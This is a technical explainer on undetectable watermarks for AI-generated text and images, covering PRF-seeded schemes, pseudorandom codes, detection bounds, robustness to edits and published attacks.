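The rest of the proof compares the random-function version with the original model. Both sample in the same way until the seed is complete. If the seed differs from all earlier seeds, the random function receives only new inputs, so every u is a fresh uniform number and each bit is 1 with probability exactly p. The marked response then has the same distribution as an unmarked one, so the observer can learn something only if a seed repeats.

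Take any earlier seed s. For the new response to have the same seed, it must begin with s, and s must have at least λ bits of entropy under the new prompt, or the generator would have continued sampling. Text with at least λ bits of entropy has probability at most 2^(−λ). With t − 1 earlier seeds, the chance of a repeat is at most (t − 1)/2^λ. Adding this up over q responses gives

advantage ≤ ε + q²/2^(λ+1).

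For λ = 128 and a billion responses, the second term is about 2⁻⁶⁹. The argument holds for any prompts. For example, if an observer copied an old seed into a prompt and told the model to start with it, the model would write those words with probability close to 1. They would add almost nothing to the running total, so the new seed would extend past them.

The term ε is unavoidable if the key is short and the number of queries is unlimited. Christ and colleagues prove this with an attack that works on any sound watermark. Suppose the key has K bits and the detector flags a fraction f of the marked responses to some prompt. An observer with unlimited computing power collects 10K/f² responses from each box (5,120 for K = 128 and f = 1/2) and runs the detector on both collections under every possible key. If the test box is marked, the detector with the true key usually flags many of its responses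 and almost none from the reference box. If both boxes contain the original model, the samples are large enough that probably no key produces such a gap by chance.

This attack needs few queries but 2¹²⁸ trial keys, so only an assumption about computing power can rule it out. The alternative is a key long enough to supply a separate random number for every bit the provider will ever write. For a billion responses of 1,024 tokens, with 128 bits per number, that key would be about 300 terabytes.

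### The detector

The detector doesn't know where the seed ends, so it tries every position. For each candidate seed, it recomputes the numbers u for the remaining n bits and adds up their scores. A bit scores ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The detector reports a mark if any total exceeds

n + λ√n.

In unmarked text, u is independent of the bit, and each score averages 1. In marked text, a bit is 1 when u is at most p, so for those bits u equals p times v, where v is uniform between 0 and 1. The score is then ln(1/p) + ln(1/v), which is ln(1/p) more than an ordinary random score. The same holds for a 0, with 1 − p in place of p. The mark therefore raises the total score by ln 2 times the empirical entropy of the marked bits. A fair coin flip scores 1.69 on average, while a bit that had probability 0.99 scores only 1.01.

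For a text of L bits fixed before the provider draws the key, Christ and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate by L × (4/5)^λ, plus the usual allowance for F. With λ = 128 and 1,024 tokens, L is 17,408 and the bound is about one in 146 million. The true rate is far lower because the factor 4/5 is a crude simplification. The most likely false alarm occurs when only one bit remains after the candidate seed. That bit exceeds the threshold with probability e⁻¹²⁹, or about 2⁻¹⁸⁶.

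The guarantee that the detector finds the mark requires an empirical entropy of at least

(4/ln 2) × λ√L.

The square root appears because the signal has to stand out from random fluctuations of about √n in the score of unmarked text. The required entropy grows more slowly than the text, so longer texts need less entropy per token on average. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* points out this advantage over later schemes that tolerate more editing.

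However, the constants make the guarantee impractical. At λ = 128, a 1,024-token response needs about 97,000 bits of entropy, but even a completely random string of that length has only 17,408. With two bits of entropy per token, a response must be about 2.3 million tokens long before the guarantee applies.

The cause is that λ is used for both the seed and the threshold. The seed needs 128 bits so that it doesn't repeat, but the threshold doesn't need a multiplier of 128. A provider could use a multiplier of 9 and ignore candidates with fewer than 5,000 bits remaining. For a text of 1,100 tokens, the false-alarm rate would still be below about 2⁻⁴⁰. If the text had two bits of entropy per token, it would pass the threshold about 97% of the time. A Huffman code, which gives common tokens shorter bit strings, would reduce L and help further.

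Christ and colleagues leave open whether the required entropy has to grow with the length of the text. They describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits for text of any length. It generates whole responses until F, applied to the response, outputs b zeros. The detector makes the same check, so its false-alarm rate is 2^(−b), but the provider has to generate 1 + 2^b responses on average to deliver one. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would require about a million attempts per answer.

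### Detecting an excerpt

The detector described so far needs the whole response. A second version of the scheme also works on excerpts. Once a stretch of ℓ bits has accumulated (2/ln 2) × λ√ℓ bits of entropy, that stretch becomes the seed for the next one. The detector works on an excerpt if the excerpt's entropy is at least (8/ln 2) × λ√L, because the excerpt then contains two complete neighbouring stretches, one to supply the seed and one to carry the mark.

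This detector has to try every start and end of the seed and every end of the marked stretch. For 1,024 tokens, it computes F about 900 billion times, compared with 150 million for the whole-response detector. At 100 million computations per second, this detector takes about two and a half hours and the whole-response detector takes about 1.5 seconds. If the designer allowed seeds to begin and end only between tokens, this detector's time would fall to about 30 seconds. The watermark would stay just as well hidden, because waiting for the end of a token only adds entropy to the seed.

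### Why predictable text cannot carry a hidden mark

A sound detector must leave the Gettysburg Address unflagged under almost every key, because the speech existed before the key did. If a model recites the speech in 76% of its answers to a prompt, at least 76% of those answers are therefore unmarked. To mark more of them, the provider would have to make the model recite the speech less often, and a user could notice the change after a few dozen requests.

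The same reasoning applies to any response with at most t bits of entropy. Each such response has probability at least 2^(−t), so there are at most 2^t of them. With t = 10 there are at most 1,024, and a few million requests are enough to measure how often each one occurs. Christ and colleagues prove that if a sound scheme marks a noticeable share of these responses, an observer can detect it with a number of queries exponential in t. This attack is infeasible at t = 128 but practical when t is small, so any undetectable scheme must leave predictable text unmarked.

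### Where a block cipher can replace the PRF

The generator and the detector can both compute F with a block cipher such as AES. But a seed and a position do not fit into one 128-bit block, and an observer can make the seed as long as the whole response by asking for predictable text. For a 1,024-token response, the seed and position can fill 137 blocks.

One solution is to compress the input with a keyed hash before encrypting it. A standard hash treats the input's blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret point. Two different inputs then collide with probability at most about 137/2¹²⁸. For responses of 1,024 tokens, the table gives the terms added to the attacker's advantage beyond ε, the advantage of attacks on AES itself. The middle column comes from the switching lemma, which bounds the difference between a random permutation and a random function.

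| Where AES replaces the PRF | Permutation instead of function | Hash collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Generator: added to the observer's advantage over a million responses | 2⁻⁶¹ | 2⁻⁵⁴ |
| Whole-response detector: added to the false-alarm rate for one text | 2⁻⁷⁵ | 2⁻⁶⁸ |
| Generator and detector together: added to the rate of missed marks for one response | at most 2⁻⁷⁵ | at most 2⁻⁶⁸ |

All these losses are small, but those in the first row are much larger than 2⁻⁸⁹, the chance that a seed repeats among a million responses. With AES, the block length therefore limits the guarantee before the seed length does. A keyed hash function that accepts long inputs, such as KMAC256, would avoid the losses in both columns.

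### Many prompts and many users

Undetectability covers an observer who sends many prompts, but the original detection guarantee covers only one response to one fixed prompt. Cohen and colleagues show that this detection guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a whole conversation. Their counterexample modifies a watermark so that the generator first runs the detector on the prompt and, if it finds a mark, answers without one. The modified scheme remains undetectable and still marks its response to any prompt fixed in advance, but a user can get an unmarked response by pasting a marked one into the next prompt.

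Christ and colleagues' scheme avoids this flaw. Cohen and colleagues prove that its detector still finds the mark when a user combines text from many responses, as long as one sufficiently random block from any response survives unchanged. Every input to F contains a seed with at least λ bits of entropy, so the user cannot predict which inputs the next response will use. The responses behave as though each had its own random function, and the guarantee for one response also holds for q responses, with at most about q times the chance of failure.

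Cohen and colleagues then use the scheme to trace text to a user's account. To embed an identifier of b bits, the provider draws two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. For each block of a response, the generator picks a random position in the identifier and marks the block with the key for that bit's value. The detector tries all 2b keys and recovers the identifier. When they wrote, ChatGPT reportedly had about 180 million monthly users. Giving each user a different identifier takes 28 bits, so the provider needs 56 keys instead of 180 million. With AES, the proof has to allow for attacks on up to 56 keys, which contribute up to 56ε to the bound, but the error from treating AES as a random function shrinks because each key handles fewer calls.

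Tracing needs much more text than detection. One block is enough to show that text came from the model, but recovering all 28 bits with a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 287 blocks:

28 × (ln 28 + ln 1,000) ≈ 287.

At 1,100 tokens per block, that is about 316,000 tokens, though they can come from different responses.

Several users might also combine their responses to confuse the tracing. The provider can counter this by taking its identifiers from a fingerprinting code, which is designed to identify at least one member of a group that mixes its copies. Film distributors can use such codes to trace leaks by varying the scenes in each reviewer's copy. For c colluders among n users, the number of blocks needed is proportional to c² log²(c) log(n) λ, and the tracing program has to compare the result with every user's codeword.

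The tracing proof also depends on undetectability. If users could tell which key marked each block, they could keep only blocks that carry the same bit of the identifier. For a detectable watermark, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee tracing only if the submitted text contains nearly all the blocks the users ever received.

### How one edit can destroy the mark

The scheme is fragile because replacing one word in the seed makes F return unrelated numbers for the rest of the response. In the 1,100-token example, replacing one of the first 64 tokens with a synonym removes the entire mark. If an editor replaces a word after the seed, the detector loses only that word's bits. With a Huffman code, however, the new word may have a bit string of a different length, which shifts all the bits after it.

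Inserting or deleting a word after the seed shifts the later bits, so the detector compares each one with the number for a different position, and the scores fall back to their unmarked average. In the 2023 version of the excerpt scheme, F took the position in the whole response as its input, so even cutting an opening sentence misaligned the numbers. In the 2024 version, Christ and colleagues count positions from the end of the seed, so cropping no longer misaligns the numbers, but changes inside a marked stretch still do. An editor can still remove the whole mark by changing one word in every stretch, since this spoils every seed.

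Shorter seeds would survive more edits but would repeat sooner. Christ and Gunn consider a simplified version with seeds of ℓ random bits. The detector tolerates errors only in much less than 1/ℓ of the bits, and seeds start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) responses. With ℓ = 128, repeats take about 2⁶⁴ responses, but the error rate must stay well below one bit in 128. With ℓ = 10, the error rate only has to stay well below one bit in ten, but a seed is likely to repeat after about 32 responses.

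## Can an undetectable watermark survive changed words?

An undetectable watermark can survive some changed words if the generator takes its hidden numbers from an error-correcting code instead of a pseudorandom function (PRF). The known guarantees hold only for long texts with plenty of random choice, and only when a limited share of the words change. They also depend on assumptions that cryptographers have tested far less than AES.

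### Why a PRF cannot absorb errors

If one bit of a PRF's input changes, the new output has no visible relation to the old one. With AES, about 64 of the 128 output bits change. A PRF has to behave this way, because an observer who saw similar outputs for neighbouring inputs could distinguish it from a random function.

A detector that relies on a PRF must therefore recover the input exactly. If the input is 128 bits of the text and each bit has a 10% chance of having changed, the whole input survives about one time in 720,000. Shorter inputs survive more often but, like the short seeds in the previous section, repeat too soon to keep the mark hidden. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (Ghentiyala and Guruswami, 2025) shows that one-way functions are enough if the share of errors shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Surviving a fixed share of errors, such as 10% of the bits in a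 text of any length, requires stronger assumptions.

Ordinary error-correcting codes survive errors but are easy to spot. The simplest one repeats each bit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000. A majority vote within each group of three corrects any single error in that group, but anyone can see the repetition.

A pseudorandom code (PRC) has to combine both properties. Its encoder produces a fresh codeword of n bits each time, and its decoder, which holds a secret key, answers yes or no. A PRC must meet these conditions:

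- **Pseudorandomness.** Without the key, no efficient observer can tell any number of codewords from random strings.
- **Error correction.** The decoder still answers yes after a stated kind and amount of change, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness.** For any string fixed before the key, the decoder answers no, except with negligible probability.

In a public-key PRC, anyone may have the encoding key, and codewords still look random to everyone without the decoding key.

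### Secret parity checks

Christ and Gunn built the first PRC from parity checks, which are sets of positions whose bits must XOR to 0. Suppose one check covers positions 1, 3 and 4, and another covers 2, 3 and 6. The string 101011 satisfies both. Flipping bit 3 breaks both checks, and flipping bit 5 breaks neither. Flipping bits 1 and 3 together still satisfies the first check because the two errors cancel.

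The provider sets up the code as follows:

1. It draws r secret checks, each on t random positions out of n.
2. It draws a random table G of bits, with n rows and g columns, in which every column satisfies all the checks.
3. It draws a random pad z of n bits.

To make a codeword, the encoder XORs a random selection of G's columns, flips each bit with a small probability, and XORs the result with the pad z. The detector removes z and counts how many checks hold. Without the pad, the detector would always report a string of zeros as marked, because that string satisfies every check.

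The codewords look random because of a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Suppose someone holds a secret string s of g bits and gives out equations, each giving the XOR of a random subset of those bits. Slightly more than g correct equations are enough to find s by the elimination method from school algebra. If 10% of the answers are wrong, elimination fails because it adds equations and the errors accumulate. The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can even tell the noisy answers from random bits. Before the pad is applied, a codeword is a list of these noisy answers, where s selects columns of G and each row of G supplies one equation.

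G must also look random, even though it satisfies the secret checks. Christ and Gunn can make G statistically close to random by making it narrow, with g proportional to log² n. But the secret s is then short, so LPN has to resist attacks that take far more than polynomial time in the length of s. A wider G needs only ordinary LPN and the planted XOR assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random table from one in which about log n of the rows XOR to zero.

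### How errors weaken the checks

If each bit is wrong with probability d, a check on t bits holds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2d)ᵗ)/2.

If each correct bit has the value +1 and each wrong bit −1, the average value is 1 − 2d, where d is the probability that a bit is wrong. The product of t independent values therefore averages (1 − 2d)ᵗ. This product is +1 exactly when the number of wrong bits is even, which is also when the check holds.

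The same formula explains why outsiders cannot use checks of their own. Someone who knows G can find more checks by elimination, but if g is 512, these typically involve about 256 bits. At a 10% error rate, the probability that such a check holds is only 8 × 10⁻²⁶ above one half, while a secret 3-bit check holds 76% of the time.

However, an outsider can also search for the short checks. With codewords of 16,384 bits, there are only about 700 billion possible 3-bit checks, which a computer can try one by one. The provider needs a larger t for secrecy and a smaller t for detection. Christ and Gunn choose a t proportional to log n, which leaves an attack that takes about n^(log n) steps. That number grows faster than any polynomial in n but far more slowly than an exponential.

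The table shows how the decay increases the number of checks the detector needs. Unmarked text satisfies half of the r checks on average, with a standard deviation of √r/2. A cut-off six standard deviations above that average gives a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion. Marked text usually passes if it averages eight standard deviations above the unmarked average, which requires 64/(1 − 2d)²ᵗ checks.

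| Error rate | A 3-bit check holds | Checks needed, t = 3 | Checks needed, t = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 244 | 1,455 |
| 25% | 56% | 4,096 | about 1 million |
| 40% | 50% | 1 million | about 390 billion |

The code has slightly fewer checks than codeword bits, so the text has to carry roughly these numbers of bits too. The cut-off in Christ and Gunn's proof is stricter, requiring more than 65,536 checks for t = 3 at a 25% error rate.

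### From codeword bits to words

The generator writes each token as a string of bits, as in the previous section's scheme, and uses one codeword bit x in choosing each text bit. Let p be the model's probability that the next text bit is 1.

- If p is at most 1/2, the generator writes 0 when x = 0, and writes 1 with probability 2p when x = 1.
- If p is above 1/2, it writes 1 when x = 1, and writes 0 with probability 2(1 − p) when x = 0.

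Suppose the model gives "river" probability 0.6 and "lake" probability 0.4, and the codeword bit x is 1 for "river" and 0 for "lake". The generator writes "river" when x = 1; when x = 0, it writes "lake" with probability 0.8 and "river" with probability 0.2. The average probability of "river" is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which matches the model's. If x were truly random, the text would have exactly the model's distribution, so anyone who could detect the watermark could also tell codewords from random strings. Each response uses a fresh codeword, so the generator needs no seed from the text.

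The text bit differs from the codeword bit with probability |p − 1/2|, which is 10% for "river" at p = 0.6 and 40% for a word at p = 0.9. The generator thus introduces errors into the codeword before anyone edits the text. If each independent source of error has an error rate d, the combined value of 1 − 2d is the product of the individual values. With 5% deliberate noise, 10% from the generator and 10% from an editor, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, so the total error rate is about 21%.

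Real models are much more predictable than the river example. In *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, Liu and Sakzad (2026) measured average error rates of 39% for GPT-2 and 44.5% for Llama-2-7B, two older open models. At those rates, even 3-bit checks would need about 39,000 tokens of unedited text from GPT-2 and 2.4 million from Llama-2-7B.

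A provider can shorten these texts by using only choices in which both values of the bit have a probability of at least 20%. For Llama-2-7B, this leaves 1.64 usable bits per token, with an error rate of 16%, and reduces the requirement to about 400 tokens. But the detector has to identify which choices the generator used, and these depend on the prompt and every earlier word. A single edit can make the detector count a choice that the generator skipped, which shifts the rest of the codeword.

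Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, implemented the text scheme on a DeepSeek model. At reasonable text quality, the tokens had too little entropy for the original detector to find the mark. They also estimate that 128-bit security needs codewords of more than 2²⁴ bits, or about a million tokens at 17 bits each. This assumes that the attacker has the public encoding key, but a provider that marks only its own output could keep that key secret. Image generators lose far less of the codeword during embedding, because each value in their starting noise is equally likely to be positive or negative.

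### Inserted and deleted words

Parity checks depend on exact positions. If an editor inserts one bit in the middle of a codeword, every later bit moves by one place. A 3-bit check is unaffected only if all its positions lie in the first half, which has probability 1/8, and the remaining checks hold half the time. So about 56% of the checks hold, the same as if the editor had flipped a quarter of the bits. A detector that tries other alignments can handle one insertion, but not many scattered through the text.

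Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by hiding each codeword bit in the majority of a long random block. If the deletions fall evenly, the detector can cut the remaining string into equal parts and take the majority of each. In a random block of T bits, the more common bit outnumbers the other by only about √T, so the majorities are right only somewhat more than half the time, and the underlying pseudorandom code must correct the rest. The blocks must be much longer than the codeword, so a 1,000-bit codeword grows to well over a million bits. The proof also treats the generator's own errors as independent, which roughly means that the text seldom repeats words. Golowich and Moitra (2024) point out in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* that earlier words strongly influence later ones in real language.

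Golowich and Moitra wanted a watermark that survives when an adversary edits a fixed share of the text, inserting, deleting or substituting at places it chooses. They argue that a fixed share is the right target because replacing 5% of the words with synonyms takes little effort. In their code, each symbol of a large alphabet corresponds to a position in a binary codeword. A symbol for position 57 carries information about bit 57 wherever it appears in the text, so deleting it removes one piece of evidence without changing which positions the other symbols correspond to.

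Their proof assumes local weak PRFs. A weak PRF has to look random only on random inputs, and a local one reads only a few bits of its input, here about log n. Unlike an AES output, an output that depends on so few bits often survives errors in the other bits. However, the alphabet has to grow with the security parameter, and the average token must have a fixed fraction of the maximum possible entropy. That maximum is 17 bits for a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, but realistic text has only about one bit per word, according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025).

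*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large alphabet. It uses a random procedure that copies a string bit by bit and, at each step, either repeats the current bit or moves on to the next. With reasonable probability, this turns two strings that are k edits apart into strings that differ in at most about k² places, and a code for substitutions can correct those differences. Because of the square, the proof covers at most n^(1−c) edits in a string of n bits, for some constant c above 0. With c = 1/2, this is about 1,000 edits in a million bits, ignoring constant factors. The share of edited bits it covers falls as the text gets longer.

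### Hiding a code with secret permutations

The parity-check codes and Golowich and Moitra's code hide a pattern of about log n positions, so an outsider can search for it in about n^(log n) steps. The construction that Christ, Golowich and colleagues published in December 2025 hides an entire efficiently decodable code behind secret permutations, and has no such small pattern.

Applying a strong pseudorandom permutation (PRP) to the codeword as a single block would hide it well, but changing one bit would make it decrypt to an unrelated block, and the code could not correct the error. Christ, Golowich and colleagues instead use one secret permutation to reorder the positions and another at each position to relabel the symbols. When the detector reverses these steps, each changed symbol affects only one position.

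To handle edits, the watermark uses a Reed-Solomon code, which represents a message as a polynomial with k coefficients and lists its values at n points. For example, let k = 2 and work modulo 7. The line 2x + 3 has the values 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 1 at x = 0 to 6, and x + 5 has the values 5, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. They agree only at x = 2, because two different lines meet at most once. If someone changes two of the seven values, five still lie on the original line and no other line passes through more than three, so the decoder can identify the original line.

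The encoder picks a random polynomial for each codeword, applies the same secret permutations every time, and replaces a fixed share of the symbols at random. Under the permuted codes conjecture, the results look random to any efficient observer. The conjecture covers every family of linear codes in which any small group of positions, up to some power of n, looks perfectly random by itself. Christ, Golowich and colleagues report that the conjecture fails in general if the encoder skips any one of the scrambling steps.

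| Step left out | How an observer can detect the code |
|---|---|
| Random replacements | An earlier attack breaks this version for Reed-Solomon codes |
| Relabelling of symbols | A few Reed-Solomon codewords are enough to reveal an algebraic relation between their values |
| Reordering of positions | With a binary code, XORing pairs of codewords cancels the relabelling, and an ordinary decoder recognises the results |

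The conjecture follows from an older one about permuted puzzles, which cryptographers had used to let people look up a database entry without revealing which one. Christ, Golowich and colleagues also prove, without assumptions, that a small number of codewords (proportional to log n) are statistically close to random if the alphabet has a fixed size. This result supports the conjecture but does not cover the large-alphabet Reed-Solomon codes they need for the watermark to survive edits.

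If the conjecture holds, there is a pseudorandom code on ordinary bits that survives a fixed share of edits, even if the editor has the detection key and unlimited computing power. The text watermark built from it works at any fixed level of entropy per token. For predictable text, however, the theorem covers only a very small share of edits, because that share is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token. Halving the entropy reduces the share about 128-fold.

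### The attack of November 2026

Liu and Sakzad tested the permuted Reed-Solomon code at the lengths of real responses. In their attack, the attacker compares two responses and counts the positions where their symbols agree. The permutations are the same for every response under one key, so they do not affect this count. Before noise, two different codewords agree in at most k − 1 positions, while two random strings can agree in any number. Noise makes this difference harder to detect, so the attacker combines the evidence from every pair in a large set of responses.

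The table gives the number of responses the attack needs if the generator uses only choices in which both bit values have a probability of at least 20%. The ranges cover two designs, one that allows for 10% extra errors from editing and one that allows for 20%.

| | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 300-word responses | 2⁴⁸ to 2⁵⁸ | 2²⁹ to 2³² |
| 500-word responses | 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸⁵ | 2³⁹ to 2⁴² |
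| Length at which the attack needs 2¹²⁸ responses | about 1,000 to 1,600 words | about 3,500 to 4,400 words |

The design that tolerates more editing is always the easier one to attack. It needs more redundancy, and redundancy is what the attack measures.

A single user could not collect 2²⁹ responses (about 540 million), but the provider in the earlier example, which serves 2³⁰ responses a day under one key, would produce that many in half a day. Comparing all the pairs takes about 2⁶³ steps. If each step took one processor cycle, this would cost roughly $30,000 at the 2018 cloud rates that Rosulek used. However, Liu and Sakzad assume that the attacker knows which choices carry bits, which depends on probabilities that users of a commercial model usually cannot see.

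Liu and Sakzad also ran the attack on real output, using a very small code of 17 symbols. With k = 2 or 3, it separated marked from unmarked text almost perfectly after 1,000 responses from GPT-2 or 500 from Llama-2-7B. The measured work was close to the prediction in most settings.

The conjecture concerns what happens as codes grow, and the attack does not refute it. The computation the attack requires grows faster than any polynomial in n, so a long enough code is safe from it. But the attack shows that the watermark in a 300-word answer falls far short of the usual 128-bit security standard, and a better attack might exist. The versions that survive edits have not yet been analyzed in a similar way.

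### How do these assumptions compare with AES?

AES is one fixed function that cryptographers have attacked for 25 years without finding a practical break. LPN is also well established, but the assumptions that pseudorandom codes add to it are recent. Christ and Gunn originally chose parameters that made the planted XOR assumption false. An anonymous reviewer noticed, and they changed the parameters without losing any results. The permuted codes conjecture was a year old in December 2026, and Liu and Sakzad knew of no earlier analysis at practical sizes.

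Newer proposals add their own assumptions. Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi (2026), in *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions*, built a public-key code that tolerates just under one flipped bit in six. They found that their direct design was easy to tell from random, and fixed it by multiplying the public key by a sparse secret matrix. Chen, Mao and Yi (2026), in *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes*, replaced parity checks with a different hidden structure and a new variant of LPN. They think this approach could lead to codes based on learning with errors, one of the more standard assumptions in cryptography.

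A watermark that tolerates many errors cannot rely on AES, with its long record, in the way that the fragile scheme of the previous section does. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* cites two proofs that a PRC for a fixed share of errors cannot be built from certain standard tools if it uses them only through their inputs and outputs. These tools include public-key encryption and random oracles, which are public functions with truly random outputs. One of the proofs is in *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles* (2025), which notes that all known PRCs depend on problems about codes being hard to solve.

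Ghentiyala and Guruswami have a code that needs no unproven hardness assumption, but it is secure only against observers with less than about n^1.5 bits of memory, where n is the codeword's length in bits. For a million-bit codeword, that limit is about 125 megabytes, ignoring constant factors, which is less memory than a modern phone has.

If the permuted codes conjecture is false, outsiders might be able to detect the mark. That would not help them destroy the underlying code with fewer edits, because the proof of error correction holds even against an editor who has the key.

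### Which edits do the theorems cover?

Every theorem here limits the number of changes but does not consider their meaning.

| Code | Changes covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Parity checks, Christ and Gunn | Any fixed share of flipped bits below 1/2, including the generator's own errors | A strong form of LPN, or LPN with planted XOR |
| Parity checks with majority blocks, Christ and Gunn | Random flips below 1/2 and random deletions below 1 | The same |
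| Indexing code, Golowich and Moitra | A fixed share of edits, for text with very high entropy per token | Local weak PRFs |
| Copying procedure, Huang and colleagues | A share of edits that shrinks as the text grows | The same as for parity checks |
| Permuted Reed-Solomon code, Christ, Golowich and colleagues | A small fixed share of edits | Permuted codes conjecture |

The watermark can also survive cropping if the remaining text has enough entropy. If tokens are assigned random bit strings, replacing a token changes about half of its bits, so replacing 10% of the tokens flips about 5% of the codeword's bits. If the new word takes up a different number of tokens, the replacement also counts as an insertion or deletion. Converting the tokens to text and back can have the same effect if the software splits a word differently.

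The proofs cover edits of this kind anywhere in the text, provided there are few enough of them. A mark in a long, varied text could therefore survive someone correcting grammar or swapping an occasional word. Golowich and Moitra have in mind what they call "honest" or "lazy" adversaries, such as an editor polishing an AI-written news article or a student with an essay due soon.

Paraphrasing changes too many words at once. Suppose a marked response contains the sentence "The committee postponed the vote because two members were ill", and a paraphrase turns it into "With two members sick, the vote was put off". The meaning is the same, but the change takes at least nine word edits, and the original has only ten words. The paraphraser chooses most of the new words independently of the codeword. The bits the detector reads from those words are wrong half the time, and at that error rate a parity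 check of any length holds exactly half the time, as it does in unmarked text.

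## How is an undetectable watermark put into images, and which edits does it survive?

Undetectable watermarks suit images better than text, because the signs (plus or minus) of the values in a diffusion generator's starting noise can carry a pseudorandom code (PRC) without the errors that predictable words cause in text. In tests, the watermark survives compression, added noise and colour changes, but cropping the image slightly and enlarging it back to its original size erases it.

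### A codeword in the signs of the noise

Gunn and colleagues tested their scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator. It makes a 512 × 512 pixel picture from a starting latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. To add the watermark, the generator draws these numbers as usual and keeps their sizes, but replaces their signs with those of a PRC codeword of +1s and −1s, using a new codeword for each picture. If the first three draws are 0.8, −1.3 and 0.2 and the codeword begins −1, −1, +1, the latent begins −0.8, −1.3, 0.2.

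The proof of undetectability takes two lines:

- If the codeword were truly random, the latent would be ordinary noise, because the bell curve is symmetric and the sign of a draw is independent of its size.
- So anyone who can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones can also tell codewords from random strings, by giving the string's signs to fresh sizes, generating a picture and applying the same test.

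Each image uses a fresh codeword, so the argument holds for any number of images and any prompts. The argument doesn't depend on how diffusion works, so it applies to any efficient generator that starts from Gaussian noise.

### Earlier marks in the noise

Tree-Ring (Wen et al., 2023) sets the values on several concentric rings to zero in the latent's Fourier transform, which describes the latent as a sum of waves. The detector checks whether the values on those rings are unusually small. Ordinary noise almost never has such rings, so the marked latent no longer follows the bell curve.

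Gaussian Shading chooses the signs with a stream cipher, which turns a key and a counter into pseudorandom bits. The generator repeats a message until it fills the latent, XORs it with these bits and uses the result as the signs. The detector reverses the XOR and takes a majority vote over the copies. If every picture has its own counter value, the signs look random and the mark is undetectable across many pictures.

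The detector then needs the counter value, which the picture does not reveal. Trying every value takes a lot of computation, so practical versions often reuse a few values or a single one, according to *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. Two pictures with the same key, counter and message have identical signs. If an observer recovered each picture's signs with 10% errors, 82% of the recovered signs would match between the two pictures. For unmarked pictures, 50% would match, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so two pictures are enough to expose the mark.

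A PRC avoids this problem because its decoder needs only the key.

### Running the generator backwards

The detector uses an encoder to convert the finished picture's pixels back into a latent. It then reverses the denoising steps, without the prompt, to estimate the noise that the generator started from. Finally, it tests the signs of the estimated noise against the secret parity checks.

The estimate is imperfect because the prompt is missing, the encoder does not exactly undo the decoder, and each reversed step is an approximation. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that only about 90% of the signs are recovered correctly from an unedited picture. The code must therefore tolerate errors in about 10% of the signs even without any edits.

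The rule from the previous section shows how much tolerance this uses up. With a 512-bit message, the code has about 15,700 checks. The table is for a detector that only counts satisfied checks and has a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion. The third column accounts for inversion errors and the small amount of noise the encoder adds on purpose. The last column gives Gunn and colleagues' estimate, ignoring constant factors, of the work an outsider needs to find a secret check by brute force.

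| Positions per check | Wrong signs tolerated in total | Share left for editing | Steps to find a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 24% | 2²⁸ |
| 7 | 16% | 7% | 2⁸⁴ |

With 7-position checks, inversion uses up most of the tolerance.

The real detector does somewhat better than simple counting because it gives more weight to recovered values farther from zero, whose signs are less likely to have flipped. With the default settings, which assume that about 28% of the signs are wrong, the detector treats a recovered value of 0.1 as 52% likely to have been positive and a value of 3 as 94% likely.

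The provider can set a limit on the false-alarm rate in advance. Gunn and colleagues prove that the rate never exceeds this limit for any picture fixed before the key, because the code's random pad makes each check hold with probability exactly 1/2, independently of the others. Their main tests used a limit of 1%, or up to 10,000 false alarms per million unmarked pictures, but a provider can set it much lower.

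A proof of robustness requires an assumption about inversion, though undetectability does not. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that if an edit changes less than a share δ of the output's symbols, the recovered random bits differ from the originals in less than a share 2δ of positions. Because 10% of the recovered bits are wrong even in unedited Stable Diffusion pictures, the model can meet this condition only if δ is above 5%. The condition also does not guarantee that the watermark survives cropping and enlargement, which can change nearly every pixel.

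### Quality and detectability in tests

Gunn and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. On prompts that users wrote for Stable Diffusion, unmarked pictures scored 63.5 and pictures with the PRC mark scored 63.7, a difference within the measurement error. Tree-Ring scored 68.7 and Gaussian Shading scored 69.9.

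Gaussian Shading reported no loss of image quality. Based on its code, Gunn and colleagues think its experiments used a new key for every image, which hides the repetition that would appear if a provider used one key for all images.

The researchers also made 100 pictures for each of ten prompts and measured how different the pictures looked from one another. The average difference was 0.757 without a watermark, 0.759 with the PRC watermark and 0.650 with Gaussian Shading. When they asked for a red rose breaking through ice, Gaussian Shading put the flower in the same place every time.

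A neural network was trained on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures to test whether it could tell them apart. With the PRC mark, it memorised its training pictures but was right only 50% of the time on new ones. It learned to recognise every other watermark tested almost perfectly.

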